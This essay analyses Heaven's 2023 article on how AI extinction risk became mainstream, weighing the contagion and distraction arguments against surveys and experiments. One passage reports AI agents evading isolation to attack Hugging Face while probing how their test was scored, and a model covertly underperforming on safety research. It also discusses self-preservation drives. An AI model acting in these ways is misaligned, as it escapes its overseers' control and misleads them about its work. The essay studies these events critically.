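# MIT Technology Review's 2023 article on how existential risk became AI's "biggest meme"

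## What the article said and what had happened before it

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven published *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* in MIT Technology Review on 19 June 2023. Twenty days earlier, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. Heaven asked why such warnings had become mainstream so suddenly, whether AI had really become more dangerous, and why the people who had built it were now raising the alarm. Rhiannon Williams (2023) introduced the piece in the magazine's daily newsletter under the same headline and suggested that "the looming specter of regulation" might be to blame for the warnings, a suspicion Heaven takes up late in the article. MIT Technology Review (2023) put the article at the top of its weekly roundup on 25 June.

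A meme, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1976 sense of the word, is an idea that spreads by imitation, whether or not it is true. Calling the fear of extinction a meme therefore does not imply that it is false, though most of the people Heaven quoted had little patience with it.

Heaven also wrote that "the Overton window has shifted". The Overton window is the range of views that people can voice in public debate without seeming extreme. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the assumptions behind fears of AI catastrophe, trace the same shift over a longer period, from science fiction into present-day debate. According to YouGov figures in the magazine New Humanist, the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023, the year of the article. Most Britons still did not rank it there. "Mainstream"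 in Heaven's sense means that people could voice the view without seeming extreme, not that most people held it.

### From ChatGPT to the CAIS statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It gave the public its first easy access to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. In the newsletter that announced Heaven's article, Melissa Heikkilä (2023) wrote that public talk about AI had gone in six months from "Chatbots generate funny sea shanties" to human extinction.

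The first of the two big public warnings was the pause letter, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March, the date given in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, but it was released on 29 March, 15 days after GPT-4. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted the text to a forum in the early hours of that day, and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it the same morning. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that the letter had come out the day before.

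The signers asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even the makers could understand or reliably control. The dangers they listed ranged from near ones, such as machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs, to the more remote loss of human control over civilisation. The request was narrower than many headlines suggested. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the organisers said they did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. They also wanted independent audits, government tracking of large concentrations of computing power and public money for safety research. The letter ended with the hope of "a long AI summer" in which society would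 have time to adapt.

Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatures on the first morning, Mathews more than 1,200 a day later, and Reuters more than 1,800 by 31 March. The total eventually passed 30,000, but no leading lab paused. Elon Musk, who had cofounded OpenAI and been its largest early donor, drew most of the attention. Steve Wozniak of Apple, Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, also signed. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, published by his institute, Mila. Four experts whose research the letter cited told Reuters they were concerned about how it had used their work, and Reuters noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute behind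 the letter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had been warning of AI catastrophe for about two decades, thought six months was far too short. In an essay in Time on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt. He thought researchers might need decades to learn how to give a very capable AI safe goals, and that an AI with the wrong goals would probably kill everyone.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the risk (Fortune, 2026). He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for the research behind today's neural networks. Meredith Whittaker objected within days. She is the president of Signal, the organisation behind the private messaging app, and Google had pushed her out in 2019, partly because she organised colleagues against a Pentagon contract. In Fast Company Middle East's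 *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she argued that the corporations controlling AI were the more pressing danger. Six weeks later she was the most prominent voice in Heaven's article.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signers, among them Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* named Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as another signer. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the pause letter, which would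 have stopped their companies' main work for half a year. The CAIS statement did not commit them to any particular action.

Politicians responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully", and the White House press secretary took questions on it. At least one signer, the security expert Bruce Schneier, had second thoughts. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he wrote on 1 June that he expected people to see new security risks coming long before the machines arrived, and concluded, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements."

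### Why CAIS wrote "extinction"

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, similarly says that existential risks are usually pictured as events that cause extinction or cripple civilisation beyond recovery. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if billions of people lived under it. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that all humans die.

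CAIS deliberately chose the narrower term. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Heaven that "existential risk" would have suited "a Rorschach-test type of statement", because the phrase can mean different things to different people. The organisers did not want readers to think that the signers were worried about a wrecked economy, so they wrote "extinction", although Hendrycks added that many of them worried about other risks too.

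The choice made the statement clearer and bolder, since anyone who doubted that AI could kill everyone now had a plain claim to reject. The signers gave no probability, date or account of how the disaster would happen. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) with John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the signers kept the text to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks told The New York Times that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

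Heaven went back to the broader term in his headline and used it through most of the article. Some of his examples fit the CAIS wording poorly. One, from a paper by Russell and fellow AI researcher Andrew Critch, is a popular chatbot that advises millions of people to drop out of college. That would be a social disaster, but far less severe than human extinction.

### How Heaven built the article

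Jonathan Low reposted Heaven's article on his blog on 20 June 2023 under the title *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. The article opens with the warnings and the famous people behind them, followed by the people who scoff. Heaven gives his own opinion from the start, calling CAIS "agenda-pushing" and writing that "AI doom follows AI hype".

Under the heading "An old fear", Heaven goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. (In 1951 Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI risk as a global environmental problem* (Häggström, 2023) quotes the passage at length.) Heaven moves on to the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the Singularity, a hypothetical date at which machines overtake people and take charge. He then summarises a three-premise argument by the philosopher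 Karina Vold that people might build a superintelligence and fail to control it.

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only do most of the intellectual work people can do. Heaven writes "superintelligence (or AGI)", as though the two were the same. The slip matters little to his argument here, because he goes on to say that badly designed or carelessly deployed machines could cause a disaster without being either. Hendrycks tells him that an AI could be dangerous because it is broken rather than all-powerful. Heaven complains that all these scenarios "rest on a string of what-ifs".

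The next part, "The doom contagion", begins with earlier advances in AI that also prompted warnings. In 2012 Hinton and his colleagues set records in ImageNet, a competition in which programs identify the contents of photographs, and in 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo began to beat human champions at the board game Go. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Musk then raised alarms about AI, though Heaven points out that none of them was an AI expert. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, dismissed such fears in 2015, comparing them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

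By 2023 the warnings came from inside the field, and even Ng told Heaven that he was "keeping an open mind". Heaven collected several explanations for the change. Ng pointed to the speed of progress. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, thought people took one sudden jump in ability as a sign of more to come. Whittaker attributed part of the change to chatting with a machine, which made it easier to imagine that a program able to imitate conversation could do almost anything else.

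In the last part, "Look to the future", Heaven writes, "There's reason to be cynical, too," because regulators were catching up with the industry and had to decide what to restrain. The European Parliament had approved its draft of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the week before. Heaven contrasts existential risk with present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. Budgets and attention are limited, he argues, so deciding which risks count also affects the risks left out.

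### Whom he quoted

In the text that Low reposted, which breaks off after a remark by Sarah Myers West, Heaven quotes nine people.

| Person | Position in June 2023 | What Heaven reports | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Director, CAIS | A faulty AI could find "alien solutions" to its goal | Warns |
| Karina Vold | Philosopher, University of Toronto; signed the CAIS statement | Arguments for the risk have to be theoretical | Warns |
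| Andrew Ng | Head of the company Landing AI | Expects "massive problems", struggles to see extinction | Between |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | "Preposterously ridiculous" | Rejects |
| Aidan Gomez | Head of the AI company Cohere | "An absurd use of our time" | Rejects |
| Meredith Whittaker | President, Signal | No more evidence than in 1950 | Rejects |
| François Chollet | AI researcher, Google | "Existential risk has always been a good story" | Sceptical |
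| Jenna Burrell | Research director, Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects | The talk skims over the present day | Sceptical |
| Sarah Myers West | Managing director, AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy | Safety is becoming a "narrow frame" for policy | Sceptical |

Of the people quoted, two warn of existential risk, six oppose that view and one is in between. Myers West is the hardest to place from Heaven's quotation alone, but a month later she told ABC News that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Her institute excerpted the ABC News report as *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms over surging industry* (2023).

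The imbalance is greater than the count suggests. Two of Hendrycks's three quoted remarks are about the wording of the CAIS statement. In the sentences quoted from her paper, Vold concedes that nobody can check such forecasts against experience. The article only paraphrases Hinton, Russell and Critch. None of the nine argues in a direct quotation that extinction is likely. Ng, Chollet and Whittaker explain why other people have come to take the risk seriously, but were not persuaded themselves.

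The critics were a mixed group. LeCun, Gomez and Chollet all worked for companies that build AI, and Whittaker had cofounded the institute that Myers West helped to run. LeCun made his remark at a press event at Meta's Paris headquarters, where Heikkilä heard him dismiss the idea that a superintelligent system would take over the world. The article probably leans toward critics partly because Heaven set out to explain why a belief was spreading, and a reporter with that question will naturally turn to people who do not share the belief.

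Together, these people make three claims. They say fear of extinction spreads because it is a gripping and contagious story, rather than because the evidence for it has grown. They say talk of extinction draws attention, money and regulation away from present harms. They also say it suits AI companies, because it makes their products look powerful and leaves their business largely undisturbed.

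## Why the warnings spread: a contagious story or better evidence

Hinton and others who had recently changed their minds attributed the new warnings to AI improving faster than they had expected. Both this explanation and the appeal of a good story can be right, since they may apply to different people, but neither shows whether the fear is justified.

### The case for contagion

Whittaker told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious" because being afraid is exciting. She also called the fear "much closer to an article of faith" than to scientific discourse, in the text that Low reposted. Chollet's remark about a good story was milder, and he added that people who talk about existential risk may mean different things and have different reasons for doing so.

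The critics' best argument is about timing. The idea of runaway machines had been around since Turing, but most people ignored it until ChatGPT let them talk to a computer. Whittaker called the leap from a program that can chat to one that can do almost anything "extrapolating without evidence". If she is right, talking to chatbots in 2022 and 2023 taught the public almost nothing about whether anyone could lose control of one.

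The plot is also very old. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council compares AI doom with religious prophecy, in which a time of trials leads to a climax that threatens humanity's survival, and then to a rescue. In a technological version, the rescuer may be a scientific breakthrough or a change in regulation instead of a god. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) likens the psychological effects on believers to those of the millenarian movements, whose members expected Christ to return and transform society. The match is loose, because those believers looked forward to a permanent utopia. Palladium also notes that fears of technological apocalypse did not appear as soon as technology began to change quickly, so a gripping plot and fast progress were apparently not enough to cause them.

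Peer review should filter out claims that are dramatic but have nothing else to support them. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic journals to see what had passed it, and found 233 records. After they removed duplicates and papers that barely touched on the subject, 81 peer-reviewed papers remained. At least two of the three authors read each one.

Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Some authors assumed that machines would become conscious as their performance improved. Others put exact-looking numbers on events that nobody knows how to measure, such as a 5 per cent chance of AGI within the next few years. Almost nobody discussed the chips, money and politics that any such machine would depend on. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence would run into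 limits of resources and physics. They concluded that most of these imagined futures were "wishful worries", a phrase for problems it would be nice to have instead of the ones people actually face.

This is good evidence that a dramatic claim can get into a respectable journal on thin support, but much weaker evidence about the risk itself. The authors left out the blogs, books and commentaries that, by their own account, dominate the debate, and they searched too early to include anything from the past two years. The complaint about consciousness also doesn't apply to some of the people who worry. Hendrycks, for example, describes a faulty system that pursues a goal in a way nobody foresaw, and such a system need not be conscious.

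### The people who changed their minds

Hinton had known the story for decades without worrying much about it. In May 2023 he told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He gave the example of robots that reroute the power grid to get more electricity.

Andrew Ng's case is more mixed. His 2015 joke about Mars was about timing. People may overcrowd Mars one day, but nobody has to plan for it yet. By 2023, fast progress in AI had weakened that argument for putting the question off. But Ng's own worries were about misuse, such as the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that had briefly pushed down the stock market, and he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.

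Hendrycks came to the subject through experiments on how deep-learning models, the large neural networks behind modern AI, can go wrong when given inputs unlike their training data. This was an observed fault in ordinary software, and it gave him a reason for concern that didn't depend on frightening stories about AI.

In June 2023 nobody could be sure that the sudden jump in ability Chollet described would lead to others. But the alarm at least outlasted the excitement over ChatGPT. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely introduced new interviews with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others for a package of stories on correcting AI hype. He found that they were still worried.

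### What the spread of a belief can prove

The popularity of a belief is evidence for it only if the belief would have been less likely to spread had it been false. As an invented example, suppose AI threatens humanity in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. Suppose also that fear of AI catches on in 90 per cent of the worlds where the threat is real and, because the story is so gripping, in 80 per cent of the worlds where it is not. Fear is then widespread in 810 worlds, 90 with a real threat and 720 without. A person who sees widespread fear should therefore put the chance of a real threat at 11 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent they started with.

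If a groundless fear caught on only 30 per cent of the time, the false alarms would fall from 720 to 270, and the threat would be real in 90 of the 360 worlds where the fear spread, or 25 per cent. The spread of the fear would then be fairly strong evidence that the threat is real.

If Whittaker's explanation is correct, people are in the first situation, and they should ignore the fear's popularity and return to whatever they believed before. They would have reason to think the risk less likely than they did before only if the fear spread more easily when it was groundless than when it was justified, and none of the sceptics in Heaven's article argued that.

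A specialist's change of mind is better evidence than a change in public mood. The story had been available to Hinton throughout his career, so its appeal does not easily explain why he accepted it in 2023. But LeCun, who was equally well placed to judge, saw the same machines improve and rejected the fear.

### From possible to likely

The argument that Heaven took from Karina Vold's 2017 paper has three premises:

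1. People may build a superintelligent machine that can outsmart every other intelligence.
2. They may be unable to control it.
3. It may do things they do not want.

Heaven concludes that people could build a machine they can't stop from doing unwanted things, "up to and including wiping us out".

Put that way, the conclusion does not follow, because events that are each possible may not be possible together. Either of two candidates might win a single seat, for example, but they cannot both win it. Perhaps any machine clever enough to escape control would also understand human wishes well enough to respect them. Then one machine might escape and a different one might do harm, but no machine would do both. To fix this, the argument has to make each premise assume the ones before it: people may build the machine; if they do, they may fail to control it; and if they fail, it may do things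 they do not want. The argument also needs a further step to reach human extinction, because a machine can do many things people do not want without killing them all.

Even the repaired version shows only that extinction is possible. The table gives the opinions of three imaginary people, and all of its numbers are invented.

| Step, assuming the ones above it | Doubter | Undecided | Worrier |
|---|---|---|---|
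| People build a superintelligence | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| They cannot control it | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| It does things they do not want | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Those things kill everyone | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| **All four happen** | **0.002%** | **1%** | **32%** |

All three people can accept Vold's argument in full, yet the worrier's final figure is about 16,000 times the doubter's. The argument works against someone who says extinction by AI is impossible, but it can't show which of the three is right.

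The multiplication also supports Heaven's complaint that the scenarios rest on a string of what-ifs, since every extra step makes a story less likely. But the overall risk does not depend on any one story. If, for illustration, three independent routes to extinction each had a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one happening would be just under 3 per cent.

Several of the routes to disaster in Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy need no superintelligence. Heaven mentions autonomous industries that pursue their own harmful economic ends, and states that build AI-powered superweapons. Critch and Russell sorted the dangers by who caused the harm, whether they acted together and whether they meant it, so a disaster in their scheme doesn't require a power-seeking machine. Heaven presents the list as one of existential risks, but the paper's title refers to "societal-scale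 risks", a wider category, which explains why the list includes a chatbot that tells people to drop out of college. The taxonomy adds to the ways AI could do enormous damage, but only some of them could plausibly kill everyone.

### "No more evidence than in 1950"

Taken literally, Whittaker's comparison with 1950 was already too strong in 2023. In 1950 nobody had a machine that could learn to write an essay, and nobody had run experiments like Hendrycks's. Her claim was easier to defend if she meant that nobody had observed AI bringing humanity close to extinction.

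In November 2025, the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi gave a longer version of her case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He went back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Sixty years later, El Louadi wrote, nobody had seen sustained self-improvement of this kind, strategic awareness in a machine, or a lethal conflict of goals that engineers could not fix. He argued that this absence should make people more sceptical. It should, but only to the extent that they would have expected to see these things by now. Good's process cannot begin until machines can do AI research, so most of those sixty years provide little evidence about it.

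Machines have since moved a good deal closer to that point. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. The people who had expected more jumps in ability were right about that much, and the gains support the premise that people may build a superintelligence.

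The other 2026 findings concern control. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

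In November OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research than on similar tasks with a different label, without disclosing it. OpenAI linked the drop to ethical doubts about the work, and thought that an open refusal would often have been the right response.

Both cases are direct evidence that AI systems can do things their developers do not want. They also lend some support to the premise about control, since the isolation failed in July and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the poor research. But people discovered both failures and studied them afterwards, so neither comes close to showing a machine that nobody can stop. Neither case involved a superintelligence or an attempt to hurt anyone. The step from unwanted behaviour to the death of everyone is still as theoretical as it was in 2023, and there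 may never be direct evidence for it because nobody would survive to collect it.

The contagion explanation has persisted despite all this. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a new wave of alarm in September 2026, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the panic to millions of people discovering that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. These people were learning what others believed, which is how a meme spreads. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, still called the extinction threat a story that the AI industry itself had imposed.

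### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out what separates worried specialists from unworried ones. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, said how well they knew certain technical terms, read a short passage and then rated the statements again.

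Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. Others saw it as an agent that might resist, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Overall, 35 per cent agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, while 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge.

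Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent also agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have held both views. The two views are consistent, because a researcher can think a danger deserves attention and still find the loudest warnings exaggerated. A catastrophe also need not mean extinction.

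Field's most interesting result is that respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. Hinton's power-hungry robots are an example. About 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of the term, and only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Field therefore suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

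His own data only modestly support that suggestion. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to study the subject, so their worry may explain their familiarity with the term. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded it. The reading hardly changed anyone's views, whether it was Russell's calm explanation or a vivid forecast of the near future, although a few minutes with one passage is a weak test. Whittaker could read the whole pattern as contagion among people who spend their time with the same texts, and Field's figures cannot rule that out.

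### Heaven in 2025 and 2026

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published on 30 October 2025, Heaven (2025) extended his criticism from the fear of AGI to the belief that it is coming at all. The full essay, which also circulated as MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*, lists three requirements for a conspiracy theory: a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a hidden truth for believers to uncover, and a hope of salvation. Heaven thought AGI just about qualified, though he admitted it was not exactly a conspiracy.

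The essay contains better evidence of contagion than the 2023 article, because Heaven traced the idea from person to person. When the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book, his former employee Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel helped set up a yearly conference on the subject in 2008, and Legg took the term with him to DeepMind, which he cofounded. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which in Goertzel's view put Yudkowsky's warnings in a form that people like Musk and Bill Gates could accept. But better evidence also played a part in Heaven's history. Goertzel told Heaven that AGI began to seem more plausible in 2023 because the technology worked better than researchers had expected.

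Heaven's sharpest criticism was that believers never let a failed prediction count against them. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many of them in the summer of 2025, they just moved their dates back. The criticism is fair for anyone who does this. David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI within about five years, told Heaven that he had it backwards and that it was the sceptics who were taking something on faith, namely that AGI would not arrive. The rapid progress that Kinniment and colleagues measured a year later fits Krueger's view better than that of Heaven, who had asked what would happen if AI stopped improving.

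In September 2026 Heaven and his colleague Grace Huckins answered readers' questions in *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered*. The Japanese edition, MIT Technology Review's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？*, credits the first answer to Huckins. She thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone. But she found that the doomers' predictions about what AI would be able to do, and how hard it would be to make it behave, had been uncomfortably accurate in recent years, which she considered reason enough to take them seriously.

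The answer after hers must be Heaven's, since only the two of them took part. He said AI would not kill everyone but might kill some people, and that an attack on vital infrastructure by a swarm of AI agents seemed less far-fetched than it once had. He also mentioned a pathogen designed by AI and an economic collapse leading to war and famine, though he thought both unlikely.

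## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. This can happen even if the fear is well founded. In the text that Low reposted, Jenna Burrell of Data & Society told Heaven that such talk is "a way to skim over everything that's happening in the present day" and suggests "we haven't seen real or serious harm yet".

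Nature's editors made the same claim that month in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, Price, 2024). They also complained that such talk encouraged countries to race one another and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

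*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives a fuller account of how the distraction would work. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues published the essay in the magazine Noema in July 2023. Three of the four belong to Mila, Bengio's institute, and the fourth is a vice president at Google.

They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have to choose what to support, and researchers cannot study everything. Attention is limited too, and because people take cues from one another about where to direct it, a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. They thought that making extinction by AI a "global priority", as the CAIS statement asked, would therefore divert effort from privacy, biased decisions, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers, but that work on these present harms would not get in the way of preventing extinction. They did not want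 research on existential risk to stop, and they conceded that talk of a rogue superintelligence might at least get policymakers interested in AI safety.

That concession weakens their case, because limited attention does not determine which problem receives less of it. Richards and colleagues also listed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration among the problems that people might neglect. If the attention comes from those, present harms from AI lose none. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possibilities. If society has a fixed amount of attention for the effects of AI, more for extinction means less for everything else. But alarm about extinction may also increase the total, and present harms will receive more attention if enough of the increase goes to them.

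Whether talk of extinction seems to draw attention from present harms can depend on whether one measures the share of coverage or the number of articles. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a week about the dangers of AI, nine on present harms and one on extinction. After a scare it runs twenty, fourteen on present harms and six on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, but readers get five more articles about them every week.

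### The argument taken apart

Swoboda and colleagues tried to make the distraction claim checkable. Most of the seven are philosophers at European universities, but Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. They reconstructed the argument as claims that talk of existential risk has four effects and that, if it has them, it distracts from present harms. They objected to each of the four claims about its effects.

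| Alleged effect | Objection by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Many academics and politicians signed the CAIS statement too, and executives in tobacco and energy dominated debates by playing risks down |
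| Companies steer public discussion toward future risks | There is little evidence of this, and Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They objected to the linking premise, arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Investors' money can pay for work on both kinds of risk, and a rule against a present harm may also reduce an existential risk. They accepted that some trade-offs exist. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data might be a high priority for someone worried about present harms but nearly useless against a rogue superintelligence.

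These objections show that nobody had established the four effects, but they don't show that no distraction occurs. The California example can also support the claim of distraction, since a governor can veto a bill only after legislators have spent time on it, and Richards and colleagues thought that time, among other things, was scarce. Their mechanism also doesn't need any of the four effects, because people with limited attention who copy one another could neglect present harms even if every company and politician behaved perfectly.

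Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answered Nature's editors with a different argument. He argued that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude ceiling on acceptable risk. Even if a doubter put the chance of extinction at only 0.002 per cent, that would be 200 times the ceiling.

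Price concluded that anyone who dismisses the risk needs to be extremely sure, and that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure. Richards and colleagues had already likened such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs any probability, however small. Price answered an objection of this kind by saying that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are nowhere near tiny. The claimed probabilities are not tiny, but they come from the people the critics distrust.

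His principle is a good reason to give the risk some attention, but it doesn't show how much is enough, or whether present harms get less attention as a result. Häggström thinks the more important question is whether the risk is real. If it is a ghost story, as Whittaker believes, there is a strong case for moving the resources elsewhere. If it is real, diverting some resources from other problems could be the right decision, and calling that a distraction assumes the risk isn't real.

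### What individuals worry about

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can refer to what individuals worry about, what the press and funders focus on, or what governments regulate. Legislators could shift their attention to extinction even if voters' views stayed the same, so evidence about voters doesn't show whether legislators have been distracted.

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

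In each study, one group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, the key measure was "capability", defined as how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 included all three measures.

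The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. They raised the capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms. The table shows their effects on those ratings, with adjusted p-values in brackets.

| Rating of present harms | First test | Study 3 |
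|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four p-values would have fallen below 0.05 by chance.

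One result weakly suggested distraction. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted p-value of 0.051 just missed the usual threshold. In Study 3 the estimate was slightly positive, and calculations from the published figures make that study hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. Unlike Study 2, Study 3 had no British participants, and people rated every statement in a category instead of one. Still, the only clear effect on present harms in the table is the rise in Study 1, the opposite of what distraction would produce.

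The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper makes a stronger claim than the results support. In the text, they wrote that they did not find consistent evidence of distraction, which is what their data support. Participants read five headlines once, whereas critics were worried about months of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of public warnings, so the study compared people who had heard a lot about extinction with people who had heard slightly more.

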